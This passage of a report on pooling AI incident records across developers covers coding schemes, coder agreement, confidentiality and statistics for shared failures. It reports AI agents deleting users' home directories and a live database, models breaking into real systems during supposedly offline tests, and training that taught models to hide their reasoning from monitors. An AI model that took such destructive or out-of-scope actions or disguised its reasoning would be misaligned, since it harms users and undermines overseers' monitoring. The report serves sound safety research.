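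*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) has the most specific scheme. It covers 150 incidents in systems that combine models with components such as search and tools, and includes only incidents with a documented root cause. It sorts 23 failure modes into five categories by where the failure began: retrieval, generation, tools, orchestration and integration. In one case, a company changed the model that indexes its documents but not the one that processes users' queries. The system wrote fluent answers from irrelevant documents for nine days before a customer complained. Other companies could use this record to check their own systems for the same mismatch.

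However, Paul and Nandy's categories have no obvious place for a weakness that a developer trained into the model. Paul and Nandy also left out cloud outages unless the system's design had made them worse. The scheme would therefore miss some of the most important ways one cause can produce failures at several developers.

### How often coders agree

Researchers usually measure agreement between coders with Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for chance in the same way as the measure of similarity between models. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

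The table compares Paul and Nandy's result with the results of three studies of other schemes. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classifies faults in how developers measure their models. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) covers AI security incidents, and Popchanovska and colleagues classify how organisations respond to incidents.

| Study | Sample | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Paul and Nandy | 150 incidents, two coders | κ = 0.84 |
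| *Evaluation Blindness* | 20 incidents, two coders | κ = 1.00 |
| Popchanovska and colleagues | Responses to incidents, two coders | κ = 0.76 overall, 0.17 for the worst subcategory |
| *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* | Five incidents, three coders | 71% overlap between their labels |

The two highest figures are weaker evidence of agreement than they appear. Paul and Nandy's coders reached 0.84 only after two rounds of reconciling their differences, which analysts at competing companies might never do. The perfect score comes from a better test, because the second coder saw only the definitions, not the author's labels. But finding no disagreements in 20 cases is compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to 15%, by the same statistical rule that applies to rare pump failures. A 15% rate would make κ about 0.81.

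The low figure of 0.17 is for measures against conflicts of interest. An overall average can therefore hide a category that coders can't apply consistently, so those running a pool should publish agreement for each code and rewrite or drop the codes with the lowest agreement. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, some of the disagreements were about whether an incident would generalise, which is close to what pooling is meant to establish. The coders knew of no standard way to assess this.

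Coders may agree more when they have better evidence. Paul and Nandy cite a study of 14 failure modes in which coders worked from records of what AI agents had done and reached a κ of 0.88. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* classified 6,639 incidents with three language models and set apart those on which the models disagreed. It reports less confidence in its results for harms described in a journalistic style than in those for security problems.

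Language models could make coding cheaper and more uniform. In Popchanovska and colleagues' study, agreement between the model and each human coder (κ of 0.84 and 0.88) was higher than agreement between the human coders. But a model that miscodes one kind of report will probably do so for every developer, and the resulting records will match because of the model's error. Using several models only partly solves this problem, because their errors overlap.

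In all these studies, the coders read the same descriptions. In a pool, each developer would describe its own system, so agreement would probably be lower. Suppose two developers have the same flaw, and each developer's analyst chooses the right code 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both analysts will choose the right code only 64% of the time, and the pool will miss about a third of these matches. With five developers, all five analysts will choose the right code only 33% of the time.

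Unrelated failures can also receive the same code by chance. If two developers each file 100 unrelated failures, there are 10,000 possible pairs. With nine equally common codes, about 1,100 of these pairs will share a code, and with 23, about 430 will. More codes reduce accidental matches but give analysts more ways to disagree. The pool's staff should therefore use matching codes to decide which narratives to compare, not as proof of a shared failure mode.

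### A minimal record

Most of the fields used to code nuclear incidents have a useful equivalent for AI. Developers may be unwilling to disclose them all, but an analyst would need roughly the following.

| Field | Nuclear counterpart | What the developer enters |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Failure mode | What the system did, without an explanation |
| Harm | None | What anyone lost, if anything |
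| System boundary | Component boundary | The model, its scaffold, its safeguards and the deployment, and which of them failed |
| Version and lineage | Manufacturer | The exact version, and the models and data from which it derives |
| Cause | Cause and confidence | The immediate and underlying causes, each marked known, suspected or unknown |
| Coupling factor | Coupling factor | Anything relevant that other developers may also use |
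| Impairment | Failed, degraded, incipient or working | How often the system fails, and in what test or use |
| Detection | Test or real demand | A test, monitoring, a customer or another developer's warning |
| Dates | Discovery and duration of the fault | When the flaw entered the system, when someone found it and when it ended |
| Corrective action | Corrective action | What the developer changed, and whether a later test confirmed the fix |
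| Search elsewhere | Observed population | For each other developer: found, not found or did not look |

The scaffold is the software that connects a model to its tools and users. In the PocketOS case, the model, the scaffold and the hosting service came from three companies. If Anthropic and the maker of Cursor each filed a record of the deletion, one event would look like the same failure at two developers. The report template that Sidhu and colleagues propose would help prevent this double counting, because the body that receives the first report gives it a number and the reporter lists each system that contributed.

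Versions are easy to record. lasertiger filed *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, a GitHub complaint about a later model, using a form for Codex problems that asked for the Codex version, the model and the operating system. Only the developer can add the model's lineage, which helps an analyst tell whether two products failed separately or inherited the same flaw.

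The impairment field needs the most adaptation. A pump with the wrong pressure setting fails whenever the plant needs it, but a flawed model may behave correctly thousands of times between failures. Recording the model as "failed" or "working" would be misleading, so the developer should report how often it fails and describe the test used to measure this.

Dates need careful definitions. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's form includes an "end date" but doesn't specify whether it means the end of the harm or the repair of the system. Their own template defines the end date as the date the system returned to normal, but its start date is still that of the incident, not of the flaw.

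Of these fields, the last is the most completely missing from public databases. Suppose two of five developers report a flaw. If the other three tested for it and found nothing, two out of five had it. If the other three never tested for it, the pooled data show only that both developers who did test had it. The records are identical in both cases unless this field shows who tested.

Developers should also start the record soon after an incident. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for only 30 days by default. A developer that waited for a second company to report the same problem might no longer have the logs to find the cause.

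### Coding the home-directory deletions

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly reported destructive or unwanted actions by their agents. The table gives codes for the two home-directory deletions and includes the companies' broader findings where they are relevant to the cause.

| Field | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Deleted the home directory | Deleted the home directory |
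| Harm | Lost files, for a handful of users | Lost files, for one user |
| Immediate cause | Confusion over HOME (known) | Expansion of a tilde (known, if the user's report is right) |
| Underlying cause | Overeagerness (suspected) | Overeagerness (suspected, with less evidence) |
| Coupling factor | The shell (known), similar training (suspected) | The same |
| Detection | Customers | A customer |

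The underlying cause is the hardest to code, even for Codex alone. Vaughan (2026) argues in *The Agentic Blast Radius* that OpenAI had predicted the deletions. In a document published with a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, OpenAI reported that the model was overeager to finish tasks and assumed it could do anything the user had not clearly prohibited. Sottiaux, however, described the deletions as an honest mistake. In the framework of Ezell and colleagues, deleting a folder on the assumption that this is allowed is an error of decision, while deleting the wrong folder by accident is an error of execution, so two analysts could reasonably choose different codes.

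OpenAI's response doesn't fully settle what caused the deletions. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that the company directed users to safer permission settings and added safeguards. According to 0dev's *OpenAI mitigates Codex file deletion issue caused by GPT-5.6 models*, it later told Codex not to reuse system settings such as HOME, strengthened checks on dangerous deletion commands and trained the model further against destructive behaviour. The instruction addresses the specific mistake and the training addresses a more general tendency, so the incident is best coded as having a known immediate cause and a suspected underlying one.

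The number of failures at OpenAI is also unclear. It-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure* reports that, according to the developer Bruno Lemos, GPT-5.6 deleted an entire live database. Confusion over the home directory would explain this only if the database was stored there, and Sottiaux described that confusion only as the most common pattern. The database deletion therefore needs its own record, with the cause listed as unknown.

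The main evidence for a shared underlying cause is that the failures are described in similar terms. In a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it had seen "a willingness to perform misaligned actions in service of completing difficult tasks". This resembles the overeagerness that OpenAI found, and both companies may have rewarded their models too strongly for finishing tasks. But the 2025 deletion involved a different model from the one in the report, and nobody has shown that the companies' training caused either incident.

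The result also depends on how broad the codes are. The Codex, Claude Code and Cursor incidents all match under a broad code such as "did not check what it was deleting", but none match under codes for the exact mistake. A pool could keep both levels, so that analysts can use the broad codes to look for common remedies and the narrow ones to look for identical flaws.

These two deletions should count as the same behaviour, with low confidence in a shared cause. The nuclear rule would often give a different result, because it has analysts assume high confidence in a shared cause when a report doesn't mention causes. That is a cautious assumption for pumps in the same plant. But public reports from AI developers often leave out the cause, so the same assumption would add many shared failures to the pool that nobody had established. Analysts should code an unreported cause as unknown until someone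 investigates it.

In the impairment field, which the table leaves out, a number can mislead without its context. Vaughan reports that GPT-5.6 took destructive actions in 0.019% of OpenAI's internal simulations, up from 0.003% for GPT-5.5. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, by hugobowne, reports that Anthropic's models failed a test of destructive actions in 25.0% of cases for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. Because the companies used different tests, these figures don't show that Mythos Preview was 40 times as destructive as GPT-5.6. Each company's figures are useful mainly for tracking its own models, and they suggest that the problem got worse at OpenAI and better at Anthropic.

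Both companies had evidently tested for destructive behaviour in general. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, which covers an earlier model, already had a section on avoiding actions that destroy data. But a general test may never include a folder named with a tilde. Each company could recreate both situations and run them many times on its own agent to find out whether the two agents have the same weakness. If both agents made both mistakes, the case for a shared failure mode would be much stronger.

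### When the categories become obsolete

Because AI changes quickly, a coding scheme that fits today's systems may not fit those of 2030. For example, Sidhu and colleagues say that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a taxonomy of AI methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Frequent revisions would solve that problem but make it hard to compare one year with the next.

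A pool can manage this if it numbers each version of the scheme and keeps the original narratives. The Agent Incident Registry partly does this. Kumar and colleagues give every record a permanent identifier and keep a supporting quotation, so that someone who disagrees with a code can check the evidence. A separate, versioned table links the records to an outside list of agent risks. When the team used new rules to add codes to old records, it kept the existing codes and recorded where the new ones came from.

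To compare years before and after the coding scheme is revised, analysts can code one year's incidents under both versions. If 100 incidents with the old code "data error" split into 70 "poisoned data" and 30 "outdated data", analysts can divide earlier "data error" totals in roughly the same proportions, though the estimates will be less accurate the further back they go. Language models should also make it practical to recode the old narratives, with people checking a sample.

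People who write incident narratives can't know which details will matter later. Sottiaux mentioned that the deletions were most common when Codex ran without a sandbox. If he had left this out, nobody could have used the record to study sandboxes. Developers should therefore keep the logs of important incidents even after writing the narrative.

The codes for causes and coupling factors will also need regular revision, because they depend on how developers build their systems. The codes for dates, methods of detection and types of harm should change much more slowly and could go unrevised for years.

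## Confidentiality, access and the incentive to report

A developer that filled in every field of the record described above would create a detailed account of its own mistake. A customer could use it in a lawsuit, a regulator could use it to open an investigation, and a competitor could use it to learn how the developer trains its models. The developer would gain little from reporting, since the warning mainly helps others. Other industries have at least partly addressed these problems.

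| Reason to keep quiet | How an existing scheme deals with it |
|---|---|
| Lawsuits | A US law keeps hospitals' reports to patient safety organisations out of most court cases |
| Penalties from a regulator | The US aviation regulator waives penalties for many pilots who report their own mistakes |
| Reputation | NASA removes names from pilots' reports before anyone else sees them |
| Trade secrets | The US nuclear regulator gives its database only to companies in the body that supplies the data |
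| Helping attackers | Security researchers usually wait for a fix before they publish a vulnerability |

Reputation is the hardest of these obstacles for AI developers, because those that search hardest for failures have the most to report. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models broke into real systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. Anthropic found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts and the fourth while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It then searched about 481 million more and found nothing else as serious. A competitor that had never searched would have had nothing to publish and would have looked safer.

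### Who can see the nuclear data

Members of the ICDE get access to each other's data by contributing their own. Chatri and colleagues explain that a contribution must be complete but can be small. A country that submits all its experience with diesel generators from 1990 to 2010 can see every member's diesel records for those years, even if it has only a few reactors and saw no failures.

The completeness rule is clever because it gives a country the same access for 20 years without a failure as for 20 years with ten, and the estimates require both kinds of record. If access depended on the number of events, the countries with the safest plants would get the least, and every country would have a reason to submit doubtful cases.

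The pool is otherwise closed. According to the ICDE Project, a government must propose a new participant, every existing member must agree, and the participant must pay an entry fee. Only the signatory organisations can use the database. The public gets the coding guidelines and the finished analyses, which so far include twelve reports on types of component and seven on topics such as plant modifications. Outsiders therefore can't check how analysts applied the guidelines to any particular event.

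AI developers could copy the completeness rule, but it works better for nuclear plants. Most members take part through regulators, which can already require plants to report many failures, whereas the AI reporting laws cover little besides severe harm. It is also easier to know when a plant's record is complete. Anthropic missed its fourth incident even though it was looking for that kind of event. A pool of AI failures would do better to define completeness by how developers searched, for example whether they had run an agreed set of checks on an agreed set of logs, than to ask them to swear that they had found everything.

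### Pilots who report themselves

The best-known confidential reporting scheme in any industry is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It grew out of a failure to share a warning between airlines. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington descended too early and narrowly missed a ridge. United warned only its own pilots. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people on board.

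The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots had a reason not to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its analysts can phone a pilot to clear up details. They then remove names and other identifying information, and NASA sends the pilot a receipt.

The receipt is valuable. If the FAA later finds that the pilot broke a rule, it will waive the fine or suspension, provided that

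- the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the pilot has had no other violation in the previous five years
- the pilot filed the report within ten days.

The FAA can still record the violation. NASA also passes on reports of accidents and crimes with the names attached, so the scheme does not protect people who report the most serious events.

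The ASRS has received more than two million reports since it began in 1976, and now receives about 100,000 a year. That is good evidence that pilots trust it, but the reports don't show how often things go wrong, and NASA warns against using them that way. A pilot who suspects that a controller noticed an error has a much stronger reason to file than one who is sure that nobody did. The system's effect on safety is also hard to measure, because flying has become far safer since 1976 but aircraft, training and air traffic control have improved too.

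An AI regulator could similarly promise not to fine developers for unintended failures they report promptly, unless somebody suffered serious harm. This would help with the near misses and minor failures that present laws leave out. But the FAA's promise doesn't bind courts or newspapers, which probably worry a large AI company more than a fine does.

### Companies that report through a third party

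An AI pool would mostly take reports from companies rather than from individuals, as pilots' reports are, so a closer model is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which collects failure data from American nuclear plants. The industry founded it after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where the operators also had not received an earlier warning. Eighteen months before the accident, the same kind of valve had stuck open at another plant, Davis-Besse, and confused the operators there in much the same way.

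INPO passes every American plant's equipment data to Idaho National Laboratory each quarter under a contract with the NRC. *NRC Reactor Operating Experience Data* (St. Germain, 2014) explains that the laboratory may publish industry averages but does not publish failure reports that identify a plant. At the time, the database listed more than a million devices, about 140,000 of them key components, so the pool includes exposure data, although outsiders can't see the records.

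The same restriction applies to data on common-cause failures. NRC (1996) asked INPO to let it distribute its new common-cause database, with limited proprietary information, to the domestic and foreign members that used INPO's data system. Two and a half years later, NRC's *Availability of Common-Cause Failure Database* (1998) offered the database only to American plant operators that belonged to INPO, because some of the source data were proprietary. But anyone can get the resulting alpha factors from Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates*.

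Publishing estimates without the data makes mistakes such as the outdated prior harder for outsiders to find. Even Ma and colleagues reported that mistake in a review revised from a document they had written only for the NRC.

American airlines have had a comparable arrangement since 2007, when MITRE began combining their flight data and safety reports for the FAA in a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing. An airline can compare its rate of unstable landings, for example, with the industry's, but it can't see any other airline's rate, and the FAA has agreed not to use the data to punish anyone. An industry and government team that now uses the programme credits its own safety measures with helping to cut the risk of death on American commercial flights by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Most of that decline came before the programme existed, so the decline is better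 evidence for cooperation on safety in general than for this kind of pooling.

METR comes closest to filling this role in AI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use inside their own companies. All four took part, which shows that competitors will give the same outsider access. But this was a pilot with a one-month assessment window, and a pool would need standard records from every member for years.

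A third party also has to stay independent of the companies that give it access. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reports that Anthropic's decision in October raised questions about independent oversight. More access improves reviews, but an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for access has a reason to avoid upsetting that company. INPO has a similar problem because the plants it collects data from are also its members.

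### When removing the name is not enough

A pilot's report of descending too early into Denver one day in March might fit hundreds of crews. But suppose five developers form a pool, and its staff circulate this record with the developer's name removed: "In March, a coding agent deleted a customer's live database. The developer had released the model in February and withdrew it nine days after the deletion." The other members could probably identify the developer from those dates.

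| Detail in the record | Developers that it could describe |
|---|---|
| Member of the pool | 5 |
| Sells a coding agent | 4 |
| Released a new model in February | 2 |
| Withdrew that model in March | 1 |

Anyone who follows the industry could work out the developer's name in a few minutes. The staff could delete the dates and the withdrawal, but an analyst needs those details to tell whether two developers had the flaw at the same time. The model's lineage is even more useful to an analyst, but it also makes the developer easier to identify.

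It makes more sense to give different people different versions of the records. The staff who compare them would see everything, including names. Members would get a description of the behaviour, a test for it and perhaps the quarter in which it happened. The public would get totals. This puts a lot of trust in a few analysts, who would need to avoid jobs at member companies for some time after leaving.

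Even a published total can reveal which members have a flaw. If the pool announces that four of its five members have it, the one member without it can tell that all its competitors do. If only one member has the flaw, that member learns that the rest do not. These deductions are harmless in a scheme with thousands of contributors, but they matter in a pool of five.

A reporting system for employees of AI developers, modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, could collect reports of failures that a company had decided not to disclose. But perhaps a dozen people would know about any one failure, so their manager could guess who had reported it. Because the system could not promise anonymity, it would need to protect employees strongly against retaliation.

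### Lawsuits, competitors, users and attackers

Suppose a developer tells the pool in March that its agent sometimes deletes live databases, and a customer loses one in June. If the customer sues in an American court, its lawyers can demand relevant documents before trial, and the March report would show that the developer knew about the danger. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the developer not to report the failure, or even not to investigate it too closely.

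American hospitals also feared that reports of their mistakes would be used against them in court. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets them send analyses of those mistakes to specialised organisations, and courts generally can't force anyone to hand these over. Patients' medical records remain available to both sides in a lawsuit. A similar law for AI could protect what a developer writes for the pool but still let courts demand the underlying logs, emails and test results. An injured customer would then be no worse off than if the pool did not exist. If the law protected those records too, developers could hide embarrassing documents by sending them to the pool.

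Existing law on sharing cyber threats would be of limited help. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected American companies from lawsuits and competition law when they shared signs of an attack. That protection probably would not apply when a coding agent deletes a database on its own initiative, because no one has attacked it. The law was also temporary, and it lapsed for several weeks in 2025.

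Competition law restricts what competitors may tell each other about their business. A narrow exchange about safety should be defensible because it covers model flaws, not commercial information such as prices. Sharing exposure data is harder to defend because competitors would like to know how many times customers use each product. Usage can also be inferred from failure rates. If the pool reports that a developer had 50 failures and a rate of 0.05 per million uses, anyone can calculate that the developer had a billion uses.

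American competition authorities used to offer a rule of thumb for hospitals that exchanged data on prices and wages. They would normally not object if a third party collected the data, the data were more than three months old, each statistic came from at least five contributors, and no contributor accounted for more than a quarter of it. The authorities withdrew this guidance in 2023, so contributors can no longer rely on it, but it shows why pooling data is harder in a small industry. A statistic about four companies' coding agents would fail the test, as would one about ten companies if a single company had half of the users. The organisers of an AI pool would be wise to ask the authorities for an opinion before starting.

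Users also have an interest in what developers share. Ezell and colleagues point out that public incident data usually omit an agent's reasoning and browser history, which investigators need but which can be sensitive. They separate what a developer should put in a report from what it should keep and show to investigators on request. For the pool, a developer could often rebuild the failure with invented data, such as fictional customers in the deleted database. Other developers could then use the reconstruction as a test. But if a chatbot encourages self-harm only after weeks of intimate conversation, an invented transcript may not reproduce the behaviour.

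When one company finds a way around its model's safeguards, it can fix its own product and then publish the details. If four other companies have the same weakness, attackers can use those details against them. The pool could withhold the details until every member has had time to test and repair its models. But a weakness that comes from a shared training method may take months to remove, and customers would meanwhile rely on systems that members know are vulnerable. Members could at least warn customers about the kind of task affected without explaining the attack.

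### Computing on data that developers keep

Cryptographers have developed ways to calculate a total without anyone seeing the numbers behind it. Boston employers have used one of these methods to measure the pay gap between men and women without showing each other or the researchers what they pay. The simplest method splits each number into random parts.

Suppose developers A, B and C have had 4, 0 and 11 failures of a certain kind. Each splits its count into three numbers that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the other two.

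| | Part for A | Part for B | Part for C | True number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 52 | −17 | −31 | 4 |
| Developer B | −40 | 28 | 12 | 0 |
| Developer C | 9 | 33 | −31 | 11 |
| Total | 21 | 44 | −50 | 15 |

Each developer adds up the parts in its own column and announces the result. The three results add up to 15, but B has seen only −17 from A and 33 from C, and can't work out from these how many failures either had. (Real systems choose the parts so that this holds exactly.) The developers could add up their uses in the same way, then divide total failures by total uses to get a pooled failure rate. This would remove much of the worry about competition law, since no developer would see another's exposure.

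A simpler approach leaves the logs with each developer. The pool's analysts write a query, such as one that counts how often an agent deleted data after being told not to. Each developer runs the query and returns only the count. This also keeps users' conversations inside the company that already has them.

Neither method shows whether the numbers are right. Developer B may have reported zero because its agent is safe, but the developer may also have failed to look for failures, or lied. Encryption makes those last two harder to detect because nobody can inspect the entry. The total of 15 also does not show whether the failures had the same cause, so somebody would still have to read the developers' accounts and ask questions.

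Encryption also doesn't stop people from using the combined result to work out a developer's number. With three developers, any two that share their numbers can subtract them from the total to find the third's. Statisticians usually prevent this by adding random noise to the result. At a common setting, the noise is typically about 1.4, which would be negligible in a count of 100,000 pilots' reports but would ruin a count of how many out of five developers have a flaw. These techniques are therefore best suited to adding up results from a standard test that every developer runs in the same way.

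### The case for publishing the evidence

Some people doubt that AI developers should pool their failures in private. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face, gives three reasons. First, companies mostly learn from what others publish, because sharing details privately with competitors is socially and legally difficult. Second, outside scientists can contribute only if they can see the evidence, and they have less to gain from moving fast than the companies' employees do. Third, people can't tell whether an evaluator is rigorous or just friendly to the company unless the evaluator shows its evidence.

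Cotra adds that people have already tried to set up a private programme for AI companies to share evidence, and found it very difficult. This should worry anyone who hopes to copy the ICDE. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement shows that developers will share some information privately, but it mainly covers threats and vulnerabilities.

METR's recent reviews show that public reports can omit important evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in redacted form in August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. But examples that appeared only in the internal version, which they had read, led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring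 was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report could not have known this and would have had too much confidence in the monitoring.

This case also gives some support to confidential review. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and the public learned that the monitoring was weaker than it looked. However, readers have to trust the reviewers' judgment of how much the examples matter. The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's own report, so they would not have known about any failure the company left out.

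A second case in the same report concerns how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. The public version put the effect at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was true, but it made the estimate sound more certain than it was.

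Publication can work well when a developer or tester includes the number of attempts. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the tests, had given the model internet access and switched off its usual cyber safeguards, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary use. Another developer could still run the same kind of test in a properly isolated copy of the network and compare the result.

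The nuclear industry uses both public and confidential reporting. American plants file event reports with the NRC that anyone can search by plant, going back to 1980, and they send more detailed equipment data to INPO in confidence. AI developers could divide their reports in a similar way, with named public reports for serious failures and a confidential pool for the far more numerous minor ones. The pool should also publish which developers searched for each flaw and how thoroughly, even if it keeps the results confidential. This would reveal few trade secrets, and a developer could no longer look safe merely because it had not searched.

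The pool would also need a rule for redactions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether anything was removed and whether any finding depended heavily on the removed material. METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also described the redactions in the public version. A pool's staff should have both rights in writing before the first developer joins, because a member with something to hide would be unlikely to grant them later.

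## Estimating shared failure from pooled AI incidents

Suppose several developers have agreed on the rules and started to contribute records. Analysts could use the pool to estimate:

- how often a failure mode occurs per unit of use
- how likely it is that a failure mode found at one developer is also present at another
- how many failure modes nobody has found yet.

No such pool exists to practise on. The AI Incident Database was founded in the hope that companies and governments would each collect and share incident data, but by its own account, this has not happened as hoped after eight years. The pools in this section are therefore invented, although researchers have tried some of the methods on real AI data.

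### Choosing a unit of exposure

The best unit of exposure is whichever comes closest to counting what Mengesha and colleagues call opportunities for harm, so the choice of unit depends on the failure mode.

| Failure mode | Suitable unit of exposure |
|---|---|
| A chatbot encourages self-harm | Conversations in which the user raises the subject |
| A coding agent deletes live data | Hours in which the agent has permission to delete it |
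| A model gives a wrong answer | Questions of the same type |
| A flaw in training teaches a model to hide its reasoning | Training runs |

The last row is based on a real mistake. Developers read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, to look for misbehaviour. If the graders that score a model during training are given this reasoning, the model may learn to disguise it. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that OpenAI's graders were given the reasoning in some of the training of its recent models, and that Anthropic had made the same mistake. How often developers make this mistake does not depend on how many conversations the models later have with users.

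The choice of unit can reverse a comparison. Suppose two developers' coding agents have each deleted ten live databases, but one developer's customers give their agents much longer tasks.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Deletions | 10 | 10 |
| Tasks | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Agent hours | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Deletions per million tasks | 10 | 50 |
| Deletions per 100,000 hours | 20 | 10 |

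Developer B's agent looks five times as dangerous per task but half as dangerous per hour. The pool should collect both figures, because analysts won't know in advance which one tracks the risk more closely. Failures may not rise in proportion to either. *Beyond Empirical Bayes* (2026), a study of road crashes, estimates from the data how quickly crashes increase with traffic instead of assuming that they double when traffic doubles. A pool could do the same for agents, since the tenth hour of a task may be riskier than the first.

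Misuse is harder to measure. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends in AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't disclose their attempts and failed attacks go unreported. A developer knows how many people use its model, but not how many of them are trying to misuse it.

Exposure records also need a clear scope. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* proposes that every important audit record state whether the observation finished, what population it came from and what it excluded. For example, a developer that searched only its English-language conversations should not count conversations in other languages as exposure.

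### Which developers form a group

The alpha-factor model assumes that every component in a group is equally reliable. The NRC therefore tells analysts that components different enough to need separate failure data should generally not be in the same group. It admits that separating them can understate the risk, because two different types of diesel generator may still share maintenance staff.

AI developers would often fail this test. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested language models on many variations of school mathematics problems. On one set, an open-weight OpenAI model failed 0.025% of the time and a Qwen model 0.061%. Both would get nearly perfect scores on an ordinary benchmark, even though the Qwen model failed more than twice as often.

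The right group also depends on the question. If the question is whether systems fail together, the group is the systems that one customer relies on. Suppose a customer gives the same 10,000 tasks to two developers' systems. Exactly one system fails on 300 of the tasks, and both fail on 60. The alpha factor for double failures is 60/360, or 17%, and both systems fail on 0.6% of tasks. If each system fails on 2.1% of tasks, independent failures would coincide on only 0.04%. The model works here much as it does for two pumps tested together, except that about four of the 60 double failures would be coincidences.

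If the question is whether the same flaw recurs, the group consists of all the developers whose systems could have it. Its size varies with the flaw. For example, only companies that sell a coding agent could have one that deletes databases. An analyst can still calculate what fraction of failure modes appear at exactly k developers, but can't multiply this fraction by a failure rate to get the probability that all the systems fail at once, as is possible for pumps, because there is no occasion when every developer's system has to work.

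The alpha factors then describe the pool's catalogue of failure modes. They are useful if the developers offer similar products, search for failures about equally well, and are similar enough that any three could replace any other three.

### Six developers and forty failure modes

In this invented example, six developers with similar products pool their records. Analysts compare causes, identify 40 failure modes, and count how many developers have found each one. The last column shows the results expected if only three of these developers pooled their records, calculated with the nuclear rule for mapping down.

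| Developers that found the mode | Modes in the pool of six | Alpha factor | Modes expected in a pool of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 55% | 18.8 |
| 2 | 9 | 22.5% | 5.9 |
| 3 | 4 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 4 | 3 | 7.5% | |
| 5 | 1 | 2.5% | |
| 6 | 1 | 2.5% | |
| Total | 40 | 100% | 27.0 |

For example, if a mode was found at two of the six developers, a random pool of three would include both of them 20% of the time, one of them 60% of the time and neither 20% of the time. On average, a pool of three would miss 13 of the 40 modes.

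Shared failure modes look less common in the smaller pool, although the systems are the same. In the pool of six, 18 of the 40 modes (45%) were found by more than one developer. In the pool of three, the figure would be 8.2 out of 27 (30%). A regulator would need to rescale the results before comparing a national pool of three developers with an international pool of six.

The proportion of shared flaws is higher from the point of view of a developer that has just found one. The six developers made 75 findings in total, counting a mode once for each developer that found it. Of these, 53 (71%) involved a mode that at least one other developer also found. This figure is higher than 45% because a mode found at six developers counts six times.

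The developer may also want to know the chance that a particular competitor has the flaw. Each of the 75 findings could be matched by any of five other developers, which makes 375 possible matches. The pool contains 128 matches, so the chance is 34%.

All these figures are uncertain because 40 modes is a small sample. Only one of the 40 modes (2.5%) appears at all six developers, and the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 0.1% to 13%.

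### Flaws that developers have but do not find

The table counts the developers that found each flaw, but others may have it without knowing. Suppose all six developers have a flaw and each has a 60% chance of finding it. All six will find it only 4.7% of the time (0.6⁶).

| Developers that find a flaw present at all six | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 3.7% |
| 2 | 13.8% |
| 3 | 27.6% |
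| 4 | 31.1% |
| 5 | 18.7% |
| 6 | 4.7% |

A failure mode that every developer has will most likely appear in the pooled incidents of only four. The three modes found at four developers might therefore all be universal, or none might be.

A single mode found at every developer is too little evidence to correct for this by scaling up. If only 4.7% of universal flaws are found at every developer, the one such mode in the pool would suggest that there are about 21 universal flaws. But 21 universal flaws should also have produced about four modes found at exactly five developers, and the pool has only one.

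The estimate for a particular competitor is easier to correct because it uses all the findings. If a competitor finds 60% of its own flaws, and 34% of a developer's flaws have been found at that competitor, then about 57% of the developer's flaws are present at the competitor (0.34/0.6). This assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. If some are easier to find than others, developers will tend to find the same ones, and the true figure will be between 34% and 57%.

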